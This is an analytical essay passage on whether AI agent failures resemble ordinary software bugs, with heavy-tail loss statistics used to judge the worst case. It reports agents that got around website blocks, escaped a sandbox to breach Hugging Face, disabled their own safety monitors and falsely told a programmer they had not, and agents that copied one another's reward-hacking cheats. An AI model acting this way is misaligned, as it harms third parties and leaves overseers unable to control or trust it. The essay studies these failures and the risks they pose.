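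The designers want the system to supply power to two towns, A and B, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only town A during certain storms. People in town B may suffer badly, but the failure does not threaten humanity's future. In a more dangerous version, the system also breaks into other computers for extra computing capacity to help it supply town A, or resists when people try to take back control of the grid.

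Both versions have the same wrong aim, and Carlsmith would call both misaligned. He compares misaligned behaviour to an employee stealing money and an ordinary malfunction to an employee giving a bad presentation. The first controller's failure is therefore goal-directed, but engineers could correct it as easily as a bug.

A bug differs from a power-seeking agent in four main ways:

- It does not search for gaps in safeguards. On the Therac-20, students' edits triggered the fault repeatedly, and the same circuits kept blocking the beam.
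- It does not adapt after a fix. Once AECL's software set the counter to a fixed number, that fault was gone.
- It does not hide. A latent fault can escape notice for years, but it does not behave differently because someone is looking.
- It does not gather resources. MCAS never gained control of anything except the stabiliser.

Carlsmith expects capable agents with flawed objectives to differ from bugs on these points because money, computing power and continued operation help with almost any objective, so a system that plans ahead and understands its situation has a reason to seek them. He treats this as an empirical prediction that could be wrong. Developers might train a controller that plans carefully to favour town A but never considers plans that would gain it power, and training would presumably discourage any power-seeking they could see. But such a system would have to understand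 that power would help and consistently ignore this, which he calls "a delicate dance".

### The Morris worm

Software could spread and hide itself long before it could plan. On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another across the early internet. He meant it to demonstrate weaknesses in network security, and it had no instructions to destroy data. But he had designed it to try several ways into each machine, disguise itself among ordinary programs and keep spreading.

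Extra copies of the worm would slow a computer down and might reveal the infection. Each new copy therefore checked whether another was already running, and if so, one of them normally shut down. Administrators could have exploited this with a decoy that imitated the worm, so Morris made about one copy in seven ignore the check and keep running.

The worm ignored its check for an existing copy in one of every seven attempts, which was far too often because Morris underestimated how often it would reach computers that already had it. Suppose each copy makes seven attempts an hour on such computers. On average one succeeds, so the number of copies doubles every hour, and one copy on a machine becomes 256 in eight hours. If only one in 70 attempts ignored the check, the number would grow by 10% an hour and reach about two in the same time.

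A common but rough estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet. Many of them ran so many copies of the worm that they became unusable. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities analyzed the worm and distributed fixes within about two days. The federal appeals court that upheld Morris's conviction in 1991 put the cost of dealing with the worm at $200 to more than $53,000 per site.

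Morris knew he was entering other people's computers without permission, but nobody wanted the machines to stop working, so the slowdown was an honest error. The error was a single badly chosen number, and it did so much damage because the rest of the program was good at getting past defences. An honest error is therefore not always passive in Carlsmith's sense. The worm was much easier to defeat, however, because it could not look for new ways in when administrators closed the gaps it used.

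### Agents that persist too hard

In 2026 OpenAI published cases of agents that looked for another way when something blocked them. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the company had described 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, a government website blocked a data request from a model that OpenAI called "highly persistent", but the model got around the block and downloaded 24 years of figures on hospital beds. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. Both models went ahead after questioning in their written reasoning whether they should.

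Training can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it. OpenAI trained a model to work alone for long periods without giving up, and it disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account that the same persistence led to unwanted behaviour when the model reached the limits of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused access, created new tests, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. This fits the locality argument well, since people noticed the problem and could still stop the model.

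A more serious case came in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the newsletter writer baronca, in *AI*, OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test and said they stayed narrowly focused on finding the answers. If that is right, the agents broke in to finish an assigned task and had no wider ambition, but they still breached Hugging Face's systems.

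*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes two cases from October that are harder to classify. One agent, which had instructions not to send messages on a workplace chat app, switched off security alerts. Another removed its own monitor while copying code and told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI has not determined whether the agents followed instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. A fault disabled FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003, so the loss of a safeguard is not in itself a sign of evasion. The second agent's false denial looks less like an ordinary bug, though AI models also make false statements by mistake.

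Forlini reports that most of the 19 incidents happened in May or June and that OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. Late discovery may do more harm here than with a bug, because an undetected bug stays the same, while a training process that fails to detect cheating can reward it. In the hospital case, the AI model that graded the work marked some of the responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating in this way, making it more likely. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading, blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and extended its monitoring to all such work.

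Developers other than OpenAI have such problems too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents in its collection *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. These collections can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave, because they depend on what companies find and choose to publish.

### Errors that agents copy from one another

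Some of OpenAI's agents used a message board to share ways of cheating, and the unwanted behaviour seems to have spread among them. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that it is unclear how strong this effect was, because agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

An experiment can separate these explanations by controlling what each agent sees. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The rules forbade writing code to suit the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass. The results below come from several of the experiments,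 all with one OpenAI model.

| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all of them | 34% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, but none on this one | 70% |
| No teammates' work on either problem | 32% |

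The fourth row is the most troubling for containment. The reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet a third of the agents who then saw the cheat copied it. Vaid suggests two reasons. The first is that acceptance may act as permission. When lone agents were told in one sentence that the system accepted any code passing the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who had neither that sentence nor teammates' work to look at. The second is that even a rejected cheat gives agents a working method. Removing rejected cheats from the shared record might therefore work better, but Vaid did not test this.

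Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Nothing in these networks was labeled "accepted". On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The cheating harmed nobody, and every task was a programming problem with the same kind of trap. The results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But the experiments show that testing agents one at a time can miss a fault. Every copy of the Therac-25's software had the defect from the start, whereas most of Vaid's agents behaved well until they saw another agent's error.

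### The Hot Mess of AI

OpenAI's persistent agents were at least pursuing something. In a 2023 essay, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed that a very intelligent system might instead behave like a "hot mess", without any consistent goal. Hägele and colleagues, with Sohl-Dickstein among them, turned this idea into a measurement. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

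Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by error, so it runs from 0, when every run goes wrong in the same way, to 1, when the errors have no consistent direction. Suppose a program should pay $100:

| What it pays | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130 every time | 900 | 0 | 0 |
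| $90 or $130, equally often | 100 | 400 | 0.8 |
| $70 or $130, equally often | 0 | 900 | 1 |

The first and last programs have the same total error. A program that pays $70 million or $130 million when it should pay $100 million would also score 1, so the score doesn't measure how large the errors are.

Multiple-choice questions have no dollar amounts to average, so Hägele and colleagues use the probabilities that a model gives to the possible answers:

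error = D(y, f̄) + average of D(f̄, f)

- y gives all the probability to the correct answer.
- f is the model's set of probabilities in one run.
- f̄ is the average over all runs, calculated from logarithms.
- D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The first D is bias² and the second is variance.

Hägele and colleagues usually ran each question at least 30 times. The main models, all from 2025, were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about how an AI would behave in matters of safety. They also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

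Across all these tasks, errors were less consistent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, which could explain the pattern, so Hägele and colleagues compared runs of the same question. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. A larger reasoning budget slightly improved consistency for every model except Sonnet 4.

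The results on model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest ones, consistency stayed about the same or fell, but the trend was noisy. In the optimiser task, larger models reduced bias faster than variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than how to move towards it reliably. In a survey, which measures opinion, respondents also judged the more intelligent animals, people, organisations and AI models to be less coherent.

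Averaging the answers from several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs, so averaging 32 runs left about 1/32 of it. This helps little when an agent deletes a database, because the deletion cannot be averaged with the results of other runs.

Hägele and colleagues forecast from these results that failures may resemble industrial accidents. In their example, an AI system intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that systems may still competently pursue goals that developers trained for but chose badly, and that this danger deserves relatively more attention. OpenAI's persistent agents seem to be an example of this danger.

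### What the critics reply

RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. A system that almost never makes mistakes could still score near 1 if its few errors were random, while a rock, which always does the same thing, would count as perfectly coherent. He also argues that the results on model size weigh against the paper's emphasis. Larger Gemma 3 models were more consistent on four of five groups of questions. His most important objection is that a deceptive system could give erratic but friendly answers while researchers were measuring it.

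In the comments on the same post, someone speaking for the research team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The paper and blog post now use the narrower term "error-incoherence", and the blog post describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. Another commenter defended the basic idea, arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, so inconsistent failures are some evidence against that danger, though extremely weak evidence.

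*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the finding about longer reasoning, which the team considers its most robust. For many questions, a short plausible argument may support only one or two answers, while a long one can support more. Long runs would then produce more varied answers because of the questions, whatever the model. A comment in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that inconsistency is little comfort either way, because humans often sabotage themselves and still control the fate of gorillas.

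The correlation found for longer reasoning holds across several models and tasks, but its cause is uncertain. The evidence that larger models become less consistent is weak. Vaid's experiments also suggest that consistency depends heavily on the situation. For a yes-or-no outcome such as cheating, error-incoherence equals one minus the share of runs that go wrong. If all of Vaid's runs were repeats of a single problem, the same model would score 0.93 (highly incoherent) when working alone, where 7% of agents cheated, and 0.06 (almost perfectly consistent) after seeing an accepted cheat.

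Published incidents could make it seem that agents mostly fail by pursuing a goal too persistently, because an agent that breaks into another company's systems gets attention, while one that wanders off task and produces nothing useful rarely does.

### Which features of past bugs carry over

| Feature of past bugs | Does it hold for capable agents? |
|---|---|
| Copies share the same fault | Yes, and agents can also copy errors from one another |
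| A fault can lie dormant until something triggers it | Yes, and the trigger can be another agent's work |
| The same conditions reproduce the fault | Less reliably, especially in long tasks |
| The harm stays within the access people gave the system | Not always, since some agents have gained more |
| A blocked action stays blocked | No, if the agent looks for another route |
| The fault does not conceal itself | Uncertain, after one agent's false denial |

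Either kind of failure can be dangerous without being dramatic if people respond badly. *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* argues that most stories of AI catastrophe need a brilliant attacker because they assume competent defenders. A moderately capable system might be enough to cause one if institutions ignore warnings. Robodebt and the Therac-25 give this some support, because the resistance to correction came from the organisations rather than the machines. But neither case came close to a catastrophe, and one commenter replies that a disaster large enough to kill everyone seems much less likely without systems far more capable than humans.

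Less consistent errors would be harder to investigate. The hospital in Tyler exposed a Therac-25 fault by reproducing it. If an agent makes a serious mistake in one run out of 1,000, testers who run the same task 100 times have a 90% chance of missing it. The mistake could still be as large as the agent's access allows, and the harm to PocketOS would have been the same even if its agent had done something different in every other run.

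The Therac-20's circuits would have blocked a dangerous beam even if a hostile program had commanded it, because the software could not switch them off. A monitor can protect people from an agent in the same way only if the agent has no permission to change the monitor and no means of getting that permission.

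## What past losses can say about the largest future loss

An AI agent that evades its monitor could cause kinds of losses that older software never did. Even for ordinary errors, past losses support a forecast only if the recorded failures resemble future ones and the record includes the failures that matter. Both conditions are doubtful for software disasters.

### How failures get onto the list

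Incident lists built from published reports make the typical failure look worse than it is, because faults that engineers catch quickly rarely get an article. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) describes one such list, the AI Incident Database, which began with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press. Eighteen of them concerned the 737 MAX crashes. McGregor notes that the incidents with the most reports are typically more damaging, more sensational or both.

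It can also miss large harms that nobody sees in one place, such as most of the deaths that the 2003 blackout probably caused.

Commercial databases record many more small failures, but they also have gaps. *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (Eling, Ibragimov and Ning, 2023) separates malicious incidents from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. The negligent incidents are close to honest errors. In one database, which gives a financial loss for only about 5% to 10% of incidents, malicious incidents cost more. In another, which includes only losses above $100,000, negligent incidents cost more. Whether honest errors appear to cost more than attacks therefore depends on which losses a database leaves out.

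An error that killed everyone would leave no record. If 1,000 civilisations each ran a 50% risk of destroying themselves, about 500 would survive, and none of the survivors would find a fatal error in their history, just as they wouldn't if the risk had been one in a million. Philosophers disagree about whether survivors may treat their own existence as evidence that the risk was low. The problem mostly concerns extinction, because an error that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of witnesses.

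### Which failures are comparable

A 50-year-old who smokes and runs marathons belongs to one group with a high risk of early death and another with a low one. The probability of an event can change with the class someone puts it in, which is called the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that this affects all the main interpretations of probability, though many philosophers treat it as a problem only for people who define probability as a frequency. He proposes that every probability is relative to some condition, but concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which condition to use.

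If only plain software bugs count, the largest past loss is the estimated $5.4 billion from the CrowdStrike outage. Including the whole 2008 financial crisis raises it to trillions of dollars.

An insurer can test its reference classes against thousands of results. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem in this way for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. The largest AI error of the coming decades is a single case, so these tools cannot settle which past losses to compare it with.

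### What a clean record can prove

Suppose every failure of some kind has the same chance *p* of becoming a catastrophe, and *n* such failures have happened without a catastrophe. The probability of that record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. That value is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

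After 300 failures without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on the chance that any one failure is catastrophic is about 1%. The true chance may be far lower, or zero, but the record alone cannot show that. If the chance were 1%, the next 100 failures would have a 63% chance of including at least one catastrophe.

The bound also depends on which failures count as comparable:

| Failures without a catastrophe | Number | 95% upper bound for each failure |
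|---|---|---|
| Cyber incidents in the larger database that Eling and colleagues used | 111,253 | 1 in 37,000 |
| A hypothetical set of serious failures | 300 | 1% |
| The main accidents from the Therac-25 to Bithumb | 12 | 22% |
| False alarms of nuclear attack in 1979, 1980 and 1983 | 3 | 63% |

(For 12 and 3 failures, 3/*n* is too rough, so the table uses the exact formula.)

The bound of 1 in 37,000 is reassuring only if the incidents behind it, such as leaked customer lists, could have become catastrophes. Most could not have, and even a million more like them would be no evidence about a failure that could become one. Someone who makes the limited-delegation reply would accept only the nuclear alarms as comparable, and perhaps not even those, since the computers could not launch anything. Someone who defends the locality argument can fairly answer that a list of 12 famous accidents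 omits thousands of failures that people contained, which makes the bound look weaker than it should.

The rule of three also assumes that *p* stays the same. No number of successful Ariane 4 flights could have bounded the risk that the same software would fail on the faster Ariane 5.

### Heavy tails

The rule of three uses only the fact that no catastrophe happened. The sizes of smaller losses contain more information, if they follow a pattern that continues upwards. Adult heights have a light tail: nobody is ten times as tall as the average person. Many kinds of loss have a heavy tail, in which a few events account for much of the total. The usual model is a power law:

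P(X > x) = (x / m)^(−α)

- P(X > x) is the probability that a loss is larger than x.
- m is the smallest loss that the pattern covers.
- α, the exponent, determines how quickly large losses become rare.

A smaller exponent α means a heavier tail. At α = 2, losses ten times as large are 100 times as rare. At α = 1 they are ten times as rare, and at α = 0.5 only about three times as rare.

The formula also gives the typical size of the largest loss. Among *n* losses, the expected number larger than x is *n* × P(X > x). Setting this to one gives:

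typical largest loss = m × n^(1/α)

If the number of events grows tenfold, the typical largest loss grows about threefold at α = 2, tenfold at α = 1 and 100-fold at α = 0.5. With 100 losses above $1 million and α = 1, the typical largest loss is $100 million, but the actual largest loss has a 90% chance of falling between about $34 million and $2 billion.

If α is 1 or less, the formula has no finite average. Real losses have a finite average, but past losses are then almost useless for estimating it, because one new loss can exceed the sum of all earlier ones.

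Researchers commonly estimate α by dividing each loss by the threshold m, averaging the natural logarithms of these ratios, and taking the inverse of that average. Losses of $2 million, $5 million and $50 million above a $1 million threshold give an α of about 0.5. Without the $50 million loss, the estimate is about 0.9. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the estimate takes roughly 100 large losses, so a dozen famous disasters are far too few for that precision.

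### Measured exponents

Blackouts have the best data. *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) estimated α at 1.31 ± 0.08 for the number of customers affected by US blackouts from 2002 to 2018. Estimates for individual utilities vary more. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) found exponents from 0.71 to 1.44 for the customer minutes lost at five US utilities. The differences between utilities are too large to be due to chance. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2025), which estimated costs for five utilities, put the 95% range for α at 0.65 to 0.82 for one utility and 1.3 to 1.6 for another that serves a mainly urban area.

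The reference class problem appears even within one company. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) sorts a single utility's large events by cause. The exponent was 0.50 for weather, 1.03 for trees, 2.51 for other causes and 1.3 overall. With ten times as many events, the largest would be about 100 times as large for weather but only 2.5 times as large for other causes. An analyst who used the overall exponent would badly underestimate how large the worst weather events could be.

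The newest study of cyber losses, *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026), used an AI model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events that hit several organisations at once. The study found more than 150 and ranked them mainly by number of victims, because total losses were unknown. Each tenfold increase in size made an event five to seven times rarer, which corresponds to an α of about 0.7 to 0.85. The study estimates that an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those years would happen about once in 206 years and cost $100 billion to $250 billion.

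If the same trend continued, a single event would reach Carlsmith's trillion dollars roughly once in 600 to 1,300 years, but that is a long extrapolation from five years of claims. The cost estimate may also be low, since it implies that the biggest event of 2020 to 2024 cost at most $2.5 billion, less than half the $5.4 billion estimated for CrowdStrike. The data also include both honest errors and attacks, which may behave differently. Eling and colleagues found that the tail of malicious losses was getting heavier, while the tail of negligent losses stayed the same or became lighter.

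Most other work also finds very heavy tails for cyber losses. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024), a review, cites exponents of 0.6 to 0.7. It also cites exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 for operational losses in eight lines of banking. Six of those estimates were below 1, but only two were clearly below it. But Kratz, Debbabi and Dacorogna studied cyber complaints to the French gendarmerie and concluded that the average loss is finite, which would put α above 1. People who complain to the police may have different losses from companies that claim on insurance.

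Nuclear accidents have the heaviest tail. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimated α at about 0.55 for the cost of accidents since 1980. Fukushima accounted for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in its data. *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023) reanalysed a similar set and got 0.49 from the largest 64 accidents, 0.76 from the largest 31 and 0.57 from the largest 13.

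| Losses | Source | α | Growth in the largest loss if events increase tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US blackouts, by customers affected | Nesti and colleagues | 1.31 | 6 times |
| Customer minutes lost at five utilities | Ahmad and Dobson | 0.71–1.44 | 5–26 times |
| Cyber events with several victims | Henderson and colleagues | 0.7–0.85 | 15–27 times |
| Nuclear accidents, by cost | *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* | 0.49–0.76 | 21–110 times |

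Few of these losses came from unintentional software errors, so the table gives a plausible range for losses from such errors, not a measurement. It is mainly useful as a warning against treating the largest past loss as a limit. Safety analysts for nuclear plants made a similar mistake. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), their method assigned almost no probability to losses far above $1 billion, but actual losses went well past that amount.

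### How delegation changes the forecast

A power law fitted to past losses describes the conditions that produced them. More delegation could change the number of failures, the cost of each one and the exponent itself. Suppose that over ten years a type of software causes 100 losses of at least $1 million, with α = 1:

| The next ten years | Typical largest loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | $100 million |
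| Ten times as many failures | $1 billion |
| Each failure also costs ten times as much | $10 billion |
| α also falls to 0.8 | $56 billion |

A careful analyst with perfect records of the first ten years would forecast $100 million and could be wrong by a factor of more than 500.

Exponents do seem to shift when demand on a system rises. Biswas and Goehring (2018), in *Load Dependence of Power Outage Statistics*, compared large US outages by time of day. The exponent was 1.15 in the daytime, when people use more electricity, and 1.78 at night. These exponents imply that about 7% of daytime outages are at least ten times the smallest size studied, compared with 1.7% at night. The pattern also held between summer and winter. Weather also varies with the hour and the season, so demand may not be the only cause.

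Nesti and colleagues attribute the heavy tail of blackout sizes to the sizes of the cities connected to the grid. In their model, a blackout's size is the total size of the cities it cuts off, and US city sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.37, close to the 1.31 for blackouts. When they made the cities more equal in size, the heavy tail disappeared. Strengthening the network made large blackouts somewhat rarer but did not change the exponent. If AI errors work in the same way, the largest losses will depend more on what people connect to AI systems than on how often those systems fail, as the limited-delegation reply predicts.

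Better safety engineering may not lighten the tail either. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear accidents became less frequent and their median cost fell by more than two-thirds, but Wheatley and colleagues found the tail grew much heavier. They suggest improved control can suppress moderate accidents but leave rare extreme ones, or even make them worse. Fuller reporting of small accidents could explain part of the fall in the median.

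### Where the tail must end

A catastrophe as Grey and Segerie define it would seriously harm about 2.3 million times as many people as the 737 MAX crashes killed. If a power law for casualties held over that range, a failure as harmful as the MAX crashes would have a 1 in 2.3 million chance of growing into a catastrophe at α = 1, and about a 1 in 1,500 chance at α = 0.5. However, none of these studies measures α for casualties of software errors. Every power law also has an upper limit in practice. An aircraft fault, for example, cannot harm more people than its fleet can reach.

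Some losses have a physical upper limit. Ahmad and Dobson assume that the worst possible blackout would cut off all of a utility's customers for a month. The worst event at any of the five utilities left customers without power for an average of 820 minutes, so even with this limit, a blackout could be more than 50 times as bad as any on record. They think the largest possible blackout probably hasn't happened yet.

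The largest possible loss may be even higher for nuclear accidents. Wheatley and colleagues note that an accident that made New York or Zurich uninhabitable could cost tens of trillions of dollars. They also found signs that the very largest accidents exceed what a power law predicts, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable beyond a certain point. The evidence is thin, with only four such cases for radiation releases and three for costs, but it suggests that the tail of a loss distribution can become heavier before it ends.

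A cap on payments often protects only the party that sets it. An insurer can cap what it pays after a nuclear accident, and the government or the public then bears the remaining losses.

The most useful ceilings on loss limit what a system can do, such as the Therac-25 being able to treat only one patient at a time. These ceilings hold whatever the exponent turns out to be, but people can raise them. Each time a company gives an agent access to another account or database, the largest possible loss rises, even if the agent has never made a mistake.
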